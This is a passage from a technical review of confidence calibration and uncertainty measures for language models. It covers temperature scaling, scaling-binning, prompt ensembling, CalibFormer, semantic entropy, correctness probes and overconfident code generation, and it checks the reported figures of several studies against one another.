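The best temperature is the one at which NLL equals average entropy on the fitting data. Write β for 1/*T*, $z_{i,y}$ for the log-probability of label *y* in case *i* before scaling, and $y_i$ for the correct label. The slope of NLL is then

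$$\frac{d\,\text{NLL}}{d\beta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\sum_{y} q_T(y \mid x_i)\,z_{i,y} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr) = \frac{\text{NLL} - \text{average entropy}}{\beta}$$

If NLL is above average entropy, raising the temperature reduces NLL. In the earlier example of sharpened probabilities, NLL was 1.20 bits and average entropy was 0.65 bits. A temperature of 4 undoes the sharpening and brings both to 0.971 bits.

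Temperature scaling worked very well on the neural networks of 2017. It cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% in a network that sorted photographs into 100 categories, and from 6.63% to 1.84% in one that classified film reviews. Matrix scaling, which fits a matrix and an offset for each label, raised the photograph network's ECE to 25.49% because it had too many parameters for the available data.

### Temperature scaling on prompted models

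*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* tested recalibration on LLaMA-2-7B with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperature in three ways: once on prompts without demonstrations, separately for each number of demonstrations, and separately for each fixed prompt. They fitted scaling-binning, described below, in the same three ways. The table gives the ECE averaged over the six demonstration counts.

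| Method and fitting data | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.099 | 0.209 | 0.122 | 0.091 |
| Temperature, no demonstrations | 0.087 | 0.177 | 0.120 | 0.108 |
| Temperature, each number | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| Temperature, each prompt | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.087 | 0.080 |
| Scaling-binning, no demonstrations | 0.052 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.012 |
| Scaling-binning, each number | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.009 |
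| Scaling-binning, each prompt | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.014 |

These averages are calculated from the individual results because several averages printed in the paper do not match those results. For SST-2 with a separate temperature for each number of demonstrations, the paper reports an average of 0.139, but the six individual results average 0.082.

Temperature scaling improved calibration only a little, and it helped most when Zhang and colleagues fitted the temperature to the exact prompt. A temperature fitted without demonstrations made calibration on AGNews worse, which is unsurprising because a model's confidence can change sharply with the first demonstration.

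Small differences in the table mean little. Without demonstrations, the three ways of fitting are the same procedure, yet on AGNews they gave ECEs of 0.067, 0.083 and 0.080.

On CB without demonstrations, temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.125 to 0.015, but this may not be a real improvement. Another table in the paper gives LLaMA-2-7B an accuracy of 0.339 in this setting, about what guessing among three labels would give. At that accuracy, a very high temperature would bring ECE close to zero by making all three labels nearly equally likely.

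It is also unclear whether the experiment tested standard temperature scaling. The paper's pseudocode divides $\mathcal{P}_\theta$, its symbol for the model's probabilities, by the temperature and then applies a softmax. The standard method divides log-probabilities instead. Under the pseudocode's version, even a temperature of 1 changes probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) to (0.71, 0.29). If the code followed the pseudocode literally, the results are weaker evidence about standard temperature scaling.

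### Why one temperature cannot repair a label preference

A prompt's bias toward one label can limit how much a single temperature improves calibration. The biased sentiment prompt described earlier always gives a confidence of 0.8, but 70% of its Positive predictions and 90% of its Negative ones are correct. Positive predictions therefore need lower confidence and Negative ones higher, but changing the temperature moves both in the same direction. If there are equally many of each, the best temperature is exactly 1, which leaves every confidence unchanged.

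An offset solves the problem. Platt scaling, applied here to the log-odds of Positive, multiplies them by a slope and adds an offset:

$$\log\frac{\tilde{p}}{1-\tilde{p}} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

With *a* = 1.10 and *b* = −0.675, a Positive probability of 0.8 becomes 0.7, and one of 0.2 becomes 0.1. This calibrates both kinds of prediction. Unlike a temperature, the offset also moves the cut-off between the labels, so it can change the model's answers.

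This suggests correcting the label bias before fitting a temperature. Zhang and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Scaling-binning

Kumar and colleagues designed scaling-binning to combine a smooth adjustment with bins:

1. Fit a scaling function, such as Platt scaling, on labelled data.
2. Sort the function's outputs into bins with equal numbers of cases. Zhang and colleagues used ten.
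3. Replace each output with the average output in its bin.

Histogram binning uses the observed accuracy in each bin, which is noisy when the bin is small. With 30 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points. Scaling-binning uses the average output of a fitted function in each bin, which is more stable because the outputs vary much less within a bin. In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, the squared calibration error of histogram binning grew roughly in proportion to the number of bins, while that of scaling-binning hardly changed.

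Binning can also improve on the scaling function, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. In a simulated example chosen to illustrate this advantage, with 3,000 cases and ten bins, the squared error was about 5.2 times lower than with scaling alone. With little data, the extra error from estimating the bin averages can outweigh this gain.

Scaling-binning reduced LLaMA-2-7B's ECE to about 0.01 on SST-2 and AGNews, far below anything temperature scaling achieved. On CB and RTE, 17 of its 36 results are above 0.1, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it brings ECE below that level. A temperature fitted to each prompt did slightly better on RTE, with an average ECE of 0.087 against 0.097 for scaling-binning. The CB results may be as low as the test can measure, since its noise floor is roughly 0.13.

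ECE does not penalize lost information, which gives an advantage to methods that output bin averages. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90, of which 95% are right, and the other half 0.70, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.05. Merging all the answers into one bin gives each a confidence of 0.80, which matches the overall accuracy, so ECE drops to 0. But the Brier score gets worse, from 0.14 to 0.16, because the confidence no longer shows which answers are more likely to be right. Using ten bins merges only answers with similar confidence, so much less information is lost, but ECE does not penalize that loss either.

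Merging outputs can also leave fewer test bins filled, which lowers the noise in ECE. On SST-2 with demonstrations, scaling-binning had ECEs between 0.004 and 0.013 when fitted to each number of demonstrations or each prompt. A perfectly calibrated model with about 93% accuracy could have an expected ECE of up to about 0.016 on the full test set of 1,821 sentences if its predictions filled ten bins evenly. The lowest reported values suggest that most outputs fell in one or two bins, or that the fitting and test data overlapped. The tables report only ECE, so they can't show how much information the method discarded.

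### Averaging over prompts

Averaging predictions from several prompts can reduce overconfidence without extra labelled data. Li and colleagues call this self-ensembling, because all the predictions come from the same model. They varied the demonstrations, the prompt wording, or both, and combined the predictions in three ways.

Suppose one prompt gives Positive and Negative probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.3, 0.7):

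- **Mean probability** averages each label's probabilities, giving (0.60, 0.40).
- **Max probability** takes the highest probability each label received, here 0.9 and 0.7, and rescales them to about (0.56, 0.44).
- **Majority vote** adds up the probabilities of the predicted labels, so Positive wins by 0.9 to 0.7. It then averages only the prompts that predicted the winner, giving (0.90, 0.10).

All three methods predict Positive, but with very different confidence. Majority vote computes confidence without the prompt that gave a different label, so it does little to reduce overconfidence.

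The confidence of a mean prediction cannot exceed the average confidence of the individual predictions, so averaging tends to improve the calibration of an overconfident model and can worsen that of an underconfident one. Max probability often lowers confidence further because it uses only the highest probability each label receives, regardless of how many prompts agree. With two labels, if nine prompts give Positive 0.9 and one gives it 0.1, the mean is 0.82, but max probability gives 0.50 because each label's highest probability is 0.9. Adding prompts cannot lower a label's highest probability, so one unusual prompt can cancel the agreement of many others.

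Li and colleagues tested self-ensembling on Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters. The results in the table use max probability and three demonstrations per prompt. The Manifestos task sorts sentences from party manifestos into eight policy areas, and the hate speech task has three labels. F1 is averaged over the labels and ranges from 0 to 100.

| What varies | Manifestos F1 | Manifestos ECE | Hate speech F1 | Hate speech ECE |
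|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 0.476 | 40.1 | 0.271 |
| Demonstrations | 13.5 | 0.415 | 40.0 | 0.233 |
| Wording | 13.3 | 0.268 | 41.0 | 0.194 |
| Both | 11.2 | 0.193 | 39.7 | 0.160 |

ECE fell in every row, and it fell most when both the demonstrations and the wording varied. Varying both also gave the lowest F1 on both tasks. On Manifestos, the model was wrong about four times in five before ensembling, so lower confidence was appropriate, but the answers did not become more useful. With majority vote instead of max probability, varying both raised ECE slightly, to 0.480 on Manifestos and 0.278 on hate speech.

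Results were better for models that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned on inputs containing demonstrations. On hate speech, varying both cut ECE from 0.251 to 0.115 and raised F1 from 58.7 to 60.1.

The paper reports an average reduction in ECE of 43%, with no loss of performance. This figure matches the average over SST-5, Manifestos and hate speech when the ensemble with the lowest test ECE is chosen for each of the four learning methods. Including ANLI, the other dataset in the full results, gives an average reduction of about a third. The ensemble with the lowest ECE often did not have the highest F1. For in-context learning on Manifestos, the paper reports a gain in F1 of 0.68 points and a fall in ECE of 0.283, but the ensemble with that fall in ECE lost 1.8 points of F1.

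The 43% excludes SST-2 and RTE, where the paper's ECEs cannot be right. For SST-2 without demonstrations, the paper reports an ECE of 0.907 at 94.7% accuracy, but the highest possible ECE for two rescaled labels at that accuracy is 0.53. The other ECEs are possible, but a mistake in shared code could affect them too.

When labelled data are available, temperature scaling appears to lower ECE more than self-ensembling does. It beat the best self-ensemble in all twelve of the paper's comparisons. With in-context learning, it reached an ECE of 0.080 on Manifestos and 0.068 on hate speech, against 0.193 and 0.160 for self-ensembling. The temperature-scaling figures come from a single run, while most of the others are averages of three.

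This contrasts with temperature scaling's weak results on LLaMA-2-7B. Flan-T5 was far too confident on these tasks, which a single temperature can largely correct, whereas LLaMA-2-7B started with a much lower ECE on three of its four tasks. This may explain part of the difference.

Li and colleagues also warn that temperature scaling can fail when the fitting data contain too many examples of some labels. Their evidence is an ECE of 0.9333 on Manifestos after such a fit. But all four learning methods have exactly that value in the table, although their F1 ranges from 14 to 37, so a coding error or a failed search for the temperature is a likely explanation.

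### Using the demonstrations as a validation set

The demonstrations in a prompt are already labelled, so Dhar and colleagues use them to recalibrate the model without collecting more examples. Like surprise calibration, their method uses the probabilities the model assigns before it reads each demonstration's label. Comparing these probabilities with the correct labels shows how far to trust the model's confidence on the task.

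The simplest approach fits a separate temperature to these predictions for each prompt. Dhar and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the model predicts each demonstration after seeing only those before it. In the other, it predicts each demonstration after seeing about half of the others, chosen at random.

A few demonstrations are very little data for fitting even a single parameter such as the temperature. If the model gets all of them right, NLL keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the search picks the lowest allowed temperature, 0.01. That turns probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) into near certainty. If the model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five demonstrations right in 59% of five-shot prompts.

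CalibFormer, the method Dhar and colleagues propose, learns from other tasks how much to conclude from a few demonstrations. It is a small transformer with 0.61 million parameters, separate from the language model. For each demonstration and for the new input, it receives five numbers:

1. the probability of the model's top label;
2. the probability of its second choice;
3. whether its previous answer was right;
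4. the probability it gave to the previous correct label;
5. the squared difference between that probability and 1.

Suppose the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.95 on the third demonstration of a two-label task, and gives its answer to the fourth a probability of 0.90. The five numbers for the fourth demonstration are 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0.05 and about 0.90. None of them depends on the topic or the label names, so the same calibrator can work on new tasks.

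CalibFormer outputs the probability that the model's answer to the new input is right. A search then finds the temperature that gives the top label this probability. If the model's probabilities are (0.80, 0.20) and CalibFormer outputs 0.65, the temperature is 2.24 and the new probabilities are (0.65, 0.35). Standard temperature scaling works in the opposite order, fitting a temperature that then determines the confidence. Neither method can change the model's answer.

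Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on predictions from three language models on ten tasks. The training loss excluded the first five demonstrations so that the calibrator would learn to use the evidence in the prompt instead of assuming a typical level of accuracy. They also altered some of the training data with random temperatures and replacement labels to cover a wider range of calibration errors.

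### How CalibFormer compares

Dhar and colleagues tested CalibFormer on models and tasks that were not used to train it. They compared it with temperature scaling and two other methods.

Permutation averaging, from a 2025 paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi, averages the predictions from five random orders of the same demonstrations. In-context calibration, from a 2024 paper by Jang and colleagues, corrects for label bias. It removes each demonstration from the prompt in turn, has the model predict that demonstration's label, and averages the resulting probabilities. It then divides the predicted probabilities for the new input by this average.

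The table shows smooth ECE and Brier score with random demonstrations, averaged over eight tasks for Phi-4-mini and four for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Brier score covers all labels.

| Method | Phi-4-mini ECE | Phi-4-mini Brier | Gemini ECE | Gemini Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 25.7% | 0.646 | 12.2% | 0.246 |
| In-context calibration | 27.8% | 0.694 | – | – |
| Permutation averaging | 21.4% | 0.612 | – | – |
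| Temperature, earlier demonstrations | 9.1% | 0.575 | 8.2% | 0.261 |
| Temperature, random half | 9.1% | 0.574 | 6.7% | 0.254 |
| CalibFormer | 7.2% | 0.560 | 4.5% | 0.223 |

CalibFormer had the best averages on both measures for both models, but temperature scaling achieved most of the same improvement in Phi-4-mini's ECE. CalibFormer was also not the best method on every task. On When2Call, its ECE was 13.1%, compared with 11.4% for the better temperature method.

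ECE should be reported with a proper score because one can improve while the other gets worse. With Gemini, both temperature methods lowered average ECE but worsened the Brier score. With Qwen3.5-9B, the version using earlier demonstrations lowered ECE from 10.2% to 7.3% but raised the Brier score from 0.308 to 0.321. A plausible cause is that prompts where the model got every demonstration right produced extreme temperatures.

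In-context calibration made Phi-4-mini worse on both measures and reduced its average accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. Dhar and colleagues suggest that subtracting a prompt's bias does harm when the demonstrations are unrepresentative. The results for spoken commands, which have 60 possible labels, fit this explanation. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to 51.1%, and ECE rose from 21.2% to 28.9%. When a label is missing from the prompt, its average probability can be tiny, and dividing by it can give an unlikely label the highest score. In-context calibration did help with sorting harmful prompts into 15 types, raising accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% and lowering ECE from 46.5% to 43.0%.

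Permutation averaging lowered ECE much less than temperature scaling did, but it was the only method that raised average accuracy, from 59.0% to 59.8%. It needs five runs of the language model for each input. CalibFormer also needs extra runs if the provider does not reveal probabilities for text in the prompt, because the language model must then predict each demonstration separately.

CalibFormer can harm a model that is already well calibrated. With similar demonstrations, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE from 4.3% to 6.3% on the counterfactual reviews and from 4.4% to 5.6% on medical questions, and the Brier score got worse in both cases. Temperature scaling did more harm than CalibFormer in both cases. CalibFormer's 2.0-point increase on reviews exceeds both reported standard deviations, 0.8 and 1.1, and the standard error of an average over ten runs is only about a third of the standard deviation.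 Dhar and colleagues nevertheless say such differences are generally within the standard error.

### What a 70% fall in ECE leaves out

In a separate comparison that pooled the three open-weight models, CalibFormer lowered ECE by 70%, from 18.12% to 5.41%. The Brier score fell by only 12%, from 0.4320 to 0.3807.

The three-part split of the Brier score given earlier measures miscalibration as the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so being overconfident by 0.18 on every answer adds only 0.18² = 0.032 to a model's Brier score for the chosen label. A recalibration method can remove nearly all of that without correcting any answers. The 70% describes the improvement in average calibration, while the 12% is closer to the improvement in the predictions as a whole.

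Other results from the same comparison suggest that learning from many other tasks matters more than the choice of architecture. Logistic regression on a seven-number summary of the model's predictions had an ECE of 5.74%, close to the 5.41% of CalibFormer, which is a transformer. Isotonic regression, which fits a confidence curve that never falls, had an ECE of 11.06%. Dhar and colleagues say it did poorly because it needs more data than a prompt contains.

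### A fair comparison

A method should at least beat a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. Dhar and colleagues do not include this baseline, but their figures are enough to calculate it for two-label tasks. If a model is right with frequency *a* and always reports *a*, its Brier score summed over both labels is 2*a*(1 − *a*). The table compares this baseline with Phi-4-mini's Brier scores on counterfactual reviews and toxic comments.

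| Method | Reviews, random | Reviews, similar | Comments, random | Comments, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.366 | 0.401 | 0.487 | 0.373 |
| Permutation averaging | 0.303 | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.337 |
| Temperature, earlier demonstrations | 0.348 | 0.364 | 0.458 | 0.354 |
| CalibFormer | 0.319 | 0.343 | 0.421 | 0.325 |
| Constant confidence | 0.343 | 0.358 | 0.398 | 0.339 |

Temperature scaling does worse than the constant in all four columns. CalibFormer does better than the constant in three, but on toxic comments with random demonstrations every method does worse. The comparison slightly favors the constant because it uses the accuracy on the test data, which a developer would have to estimate from labelled examples.

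Which method does better can also depend on whether ECE or the Brier score is used. On the reviews with random demonstrations, CalibFormer has the lower ECE, 4.7% against 8.4% for permutation averaging, but permutation averaging has the better Brier score.

A fair comparison of recalibration methods could go as follows:

1. **Give every method the same labelled examples.** Each method can use them as demonstrations, as fitting data or as both. Choose all settings, including the number of bins and the way of combining prompts, before looking at the test results.

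2. **Include simple baselines.** These should be the uncorrected model, a temperature fitted on the same examples, and a constant confidence equal to the accuracy on those examples. For a method that needs several runs per input, add a plain average over the same number of runs.

3. **Measure ECE for each prompt.** Choose a set of prompts in advance and run every method on all of them with the same test cases. Report the average ECE and its spread. Dhar and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, drew new demonstrations for each test input, so their ECEs pool many prompts.

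4. **Make the test large enough.** At a confidence of 0.8 with ten evenly filled bins, it takes about 2,550 cases per prompt to bring the noise floor down to 0.02. If that many are not available, use the debiased estimator, and simulate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get on the same test.

5. **Rank the methods by NLL or Brier score, and report ECE and AUROC beside it.** On a two-label task, a single temperature cannot change AUROC, so any gain must come from a method that uses more information. For the Brier score, subtract one method's score from the other's on each test case and compute the standard error of the average difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 2,500 cases is 0.004, so an improvement of 0.003 on a single prompt is too small to establish a winner.

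## Entropy and calibration error for free-text answers

The methods so far all start from a short list of allowed labels, but no such list exists when the answer is a sentence, a program or a chain of reasoning. Many different texts can mean the same thing, and any single wording may have a tiny probability even if the total probability of its meaning is high. The formula for ECE stays the same. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, it still requires only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, but now the researcher has to define both.

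### What counts as correct

Researchers usually grade short factual answers by comparing the model's text with a reference answer, which can be too narrow. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists a question about which model of the atom people often call the planetary model. The language model answered "Rutherford model" with a confidence of 0.692. This counted as a mistake because the reference answer was the Bohr model, although physicists use the name for Rutherford's model too.

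A program usually counts as correct if it passes a set of tests, so the result depends on how thorough the tests are. For a mathematics problem, researchers usually check only the final number, so a chain of reasoning with a faulty step counts as correct if it still reaches the right answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that calibration should also be checked along the whole chain, because a confident early mistake often leads to a wrong final answer.

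Translations and summaries get graded scores, so someone has to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct. Suppose a model gives every translation a confidence of 0.7, and 70% of the translations score above 50 points but only 50% score above 60. ECE is 0 with a cut-off of 50 and 0.20 with a cut-off of 60.

### Five scores for one answer

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia with "The capital is Canberra." The five tokens, including the full stop, have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.99 (the figures are invented). At each step, one other token has the remaining probability. The alternative to "Canberra" is "Sydney", with a probability of 0.40. The alternatives at the other steps change only the wording and lead to the same choice between the two cities.

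The second column of figures shows what happens if the model adds ten routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.99.

| Score | Short answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.39 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 95% |

The model names Canberra, in any wording, with probability 0.60. Sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities, is lower because it covers only this exact text. Length normalization averages the one difficult choice with the four easy tokens, which makes the uncertainty in that choice harder to see, especially in longer answers.

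The lowest token probability is exactly right here only because the least certain token is the one that names the city. If the model were equally likely to begin with "The" or "It's", the lowest probability would be at most 0.50, even though the choice of city had not changed.

Mean token entropy, which averages vocabulary entropy over all steps, falls by more than half when the answer gets longer. Stated confidence is measured separately and may not match the 0.60.

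### Semantic entropy

Adding up the probability of every wording of an answer would solve the problem, but there are too many wordings to list. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 as an approximation, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect false answers in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A smaller language model trained to judge implication usually makes this decision.
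3. Estimate the probability of each group, and take the entropy of the groups.

One question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, asks which novelist helped to introduce the pillar box while working for the Post Office. Suppose five samples are "Anthony Trollope", "Trollope", "It was Anthony Trollope", "Charles Dickens" and "Thomas Hardy". The first three form one group and the other two stand alone, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

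$$H = 0.6 \times 0.737 + 0.2 \times 2.322 + 0.2 \times 2.322 = 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

Treating the five texts as five different answers would give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples.

This calculation estimates the groups' probabilities by counting. Another version adds up the sequence probabilities of the texts in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. If the five texts have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02, the groups' probabilities are 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03, and entropy is only 0.85 bits. A paper should therefore specify which version it used.

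The grouping rule can also separate two answers that are both acceptable. For example, "Southwark" implies "London" but not the reverse, so the rule puts them in different groups.

Semantic entropy removes differences in wording, but like all entropy it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. When the correct answer was Trollope, one of the models that Srey and colleagues tested answered "Charles Dickens" with an entropy-based confidence of 0.877.

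### When the model lacks information

Entropy should rise when the model has less information. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested this by removing text the model needed. The experiment used 400 paragraphs from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with one question for each. GPT-4o mini answered every question ten times in one to three words. The prompt included the full paragraph, its first 50%, 30% or 10%, or none of it.

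The study computed entropy and confidence from the same ten answers. For entropy, it grouped answers whose text matched exactly after minor normalization. Confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. With half of each paragraph, entropy explained 24.3% of the variation in accuracy and confidence explained 18.6%. With a tenth of each paragraph, entropy explained 24.9% and confidence explained 21.2%.

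Entropy has the advantage of also reflecting how the less common answers are spread. The result supports using entropy as a warning sign, but both scores left about three quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained. These figures describe how well a fitted curve predicts accuracy, which is different from calibration.

Confidence was miscalibrated on the 148 questions that depended most on the paragraph. As text was removed from it, accuracy fell to 0.05 while confidence stayed at 0.52. Scoring each sampled answer with that confidence would give an ECE of at least 0.47. However, van Buuren chose these questions partly because their entropy was high without the paragraph and low with it, so entropy was bound to perform well on them.

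On another 41 of the 400 questions, the model was right with the full paragraph but gave the same wrong answer almost every time without it. Asked what "AFC" stands for, it named the Asian Football Confederation instead of the American Football Conference. On 54 other questions, it gave the same right answer with or without the paragraph. Entropy was close to zero for all 95 questions, so it could not separate the 41 wrong answers from the 54 right ones.

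### Refusals

If the available information is not enough to answer a question, the best response may be a refusal. But if a model says "I don't have enough information" in five different wordings, the semantic entropy of those responses is zero, and an automatic system would rank them with the model's most confident answers.

Refusals can change ECE a great deal. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 48 right. It refuses the other 40 every time, so their entropy is zero, which the code converts into a confidence of 1. ECE is 0 on the answered questions alone, but 0.40 on all 100 if the refusals count as wrong answers.

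Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The simplest approach is to identify refusals first, report how common they are, and compute ECE on the remaining answers. This distinction is easy to miss because, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake.

### Confident mistakes on factual questions

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied systems that answer only when a risk score is low enough. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical questions. They compared semantic entropy and two other entropy-based scores with a correctness probe. The probe is a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that uses the model's internal activations on the prompt to predict whether the answer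 will be right.

On TriviaQA, the better score depended on the model:

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including a substantial number of wrong ones. This is a problem for a system that has to stay below a chosen error rate. If 15% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring the error rate below 15%, because every threshold accepts either all of these answers or none. The probe gave the zero-entropy answers different scores and often scored the wrong ones as riskier.

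Phillips and colleagues then combined each entropy score with the probe. For target error rates between 5% and 30%, they set the threshold on labelled data and measured how far the actual error rate on new questions was from each target. They preferred this measure to ECE because a user cares about the error rate at the threshold they use, not the average gap over all confidences.

Combining the scores generally improved both the ranking and the control of errors. On the biomedical questions, the entropy scores alone could not bring Ministral's error rate down to 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions, and adding the probe lowered the error rate it could reach. The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, where the probe did not reliably bring error rates closer to their targets. The medical questions were the hardest, and Phillips and colleagues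 suggest that low accuracy made the probe harder to calibrate.

The probe had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples, which entropy uses only to set the threshold. The combination was also fitted on the same examples as the probe, which slightly favours it. The results are still good evidence that a model's activations contain information about mistakes that its sampled answers do not reveal.

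Results for semantic entropy also vary greatly between studies. Ou, Liang and colleagues (*The Origins of Stochasticity*, 2026) and Srey and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA too, using versions of two of the same models.

| Study | AUROC, Llama 3.2 3B | AUROC, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | 0.884 | 0.844 |
| Ou and colleagues | 0.814 | 0.753 |
| Srey and colleagues | 0.521 | 0.498 |

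The same method therefore looks excellent in one study and useless in another. Differences in sampling, grouping, model release or the rule for judging answers correct could contribute, and the published results do not show which mattered. A developer should measure AUROC on the system they plan to use instead of relying on a published figure.

### Programs that fail their tests

Token probabilities are an even weaker guide to whether a program works. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested four open code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a program that compares every pair of elements in a list passes, while a program for the same task that compares only neighbouring elements fails. The two programs have similar average token probabilities because every line of the faulty one is ordinary code.

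One study computed 17 scores, including token entropy, agreement among samples and another language model's verdict, for programs written for two sets of short tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Even the best score for each model and task set separated passing from failing programs with an AUROC of only 0.598 to 0.696, and which score was best varied by model and task set. The AUROC of average token entropy ranged from 0.524 to 0.639. It was lowest for OpenCoder on MBPP+, where the entropies of passing and failing programs overlapped almost completely.

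The table shows how often the programs with the highest average token probability passed. A developer might hope to keep only those programs. BigCodeBench is a set of harder tasks that use many software libraries.

| Model and tasks | All programs | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46.0% | 65.8% |
| OpenCoder, MBPP+ | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0% |
| QwenCoder, BigCodeBench | 8.2% | 0% |

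The top tenth of MBPP+ contains only 38 programs, so those percentages have a standard error of seven or eight points. The zeros on BigCodeBench are harder to attribute to chance. A random tenth would contain about seven passing programs for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a thousand for either model. Selecting by average entropy also yielded no passing programs for either model.

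Recalibration made the confidences more accurate but hardly more useful. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Rathnasuriya and Yang used Platt scaling to turn average token confidence into a probability that the generated code passes its tests. This improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, but always predicting the overall pass rate of 46% would also score 0.248.

### How much information a good ranking needs

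Srey and colleagues prove that a score cannot rank answers well if it carries little information about whether they are right. For a score *S* and overall accuracy $p_c$,

$$\left|\,\text{AUROC}(S) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{I(C,S)}{2\,p_c(1-p_c)}}$$

Here *C* records whether an answer is right, and *I*(*C*, *S*) is the mutual information between the two, in nats. The proof has three steps:

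1. Compare the distribution of scores for right answers with the distribution for wrong ones. Their total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of scores. AUROC cannot differ from 0.5 by more than δ.
2. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality relates this distance to information. Applied to both distributions, it gives $I(C,S) \geq 2p_c(1-p_c)\,\delta^2$.
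3. Solving for δ gives the limit.

If half the answers are right and the score carries 0.01 nats of information, AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64.

The theorem assumes a fixed rule for deciding which answers are true, and scores that vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero. Semantic entropy breaks the second assumption because many answers share a value of zero. The proof still works if AUROC counts each tie as half. The limit applies to the true values of the information and AUROC, not to noisy estimates from a small test.

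The limit is fairly weak. At 50% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.70 requires at least 0.02 nats, which is only 3% of the 0.693 nats needed to know for certain which answers are right. Above 0.125 nats, the limit allows any AUROC.

The converse of the theorem is also false. Suppose all the right answers have medium scores, while half the wrong ones have very low scores and half have very high scores. The AUROC is then 0.5, even though every mistake can be identified from its score.

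A second theorem shows that entropy can be uninformative in principle. In its example, a model chooses between one right answer and one wrong answer with equal probability. The two texts first differ at a single token, and every other token is certain. Whichever answer the model gives, entropy is 1 bit at that token and zero at every other token, so it cannot help rank the two answers.

Like the earlier model that always reports 0.7, this one is perfectly calibrated but provides no way to find its mistakes. The theorem does not show how often real models behave like this.

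### Moderate ranking with very poor calibration

The opposite combination is common in published results. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods for measuring uncertainty and found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 69.9% but an ECE of 66.2% when Qwen3-1.7B answered TriviaQA questions directly.

These figures are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the model's confidences were too high throughout, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, so it got at least 66% of these questions wrong.

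But semantic entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted to one before its ECE can be computed, and the result depends on the formula. The five answers about the pillar box could have a confidence of 0.60 (the share of the largest group), 0.51, 0.41 or 0.39, depending on which formula from the entropy section the code uses. Ou and colleagues do not specify their conversion when they describe their measures, so the 66.2% reflects both semantic entropy and an unknown formula.

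Another of their results shows that a conversion can give every answer the same confidence. On mathematics problems where Qwen3-1.7B reasoned before answering, a token-probability score called MaxTokProb had a Brier score of exactly 25.00%, with no variation between repeated calculations. That happens only if every answer has a confidence of 0.50.

Some of the figures are also impossible. When the same model answers the mathematics problems directly, Ecc, a score based on agreement among samples, has an ECE of 42.6% and a Brier score of 2.9%. ECE cannot exceed the square root of the Brier score, which is about 17% here. The TriviaQA figures for semantic entropy are within this limit.

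Choosing a method by ECE would give a poor result here. Of the 16 methods tested with Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, Ecc had the lowest ECE (40.6%), but its AUROC was 36.6%, so it ranked answers worse than chance. Ou and colleagues rank the methods overall by averaging results over seven measures, which puts two other agreement-based scores first. ECE, maximum calibration error and the Brier score all depend on the conversion, so a different formula could change that order.

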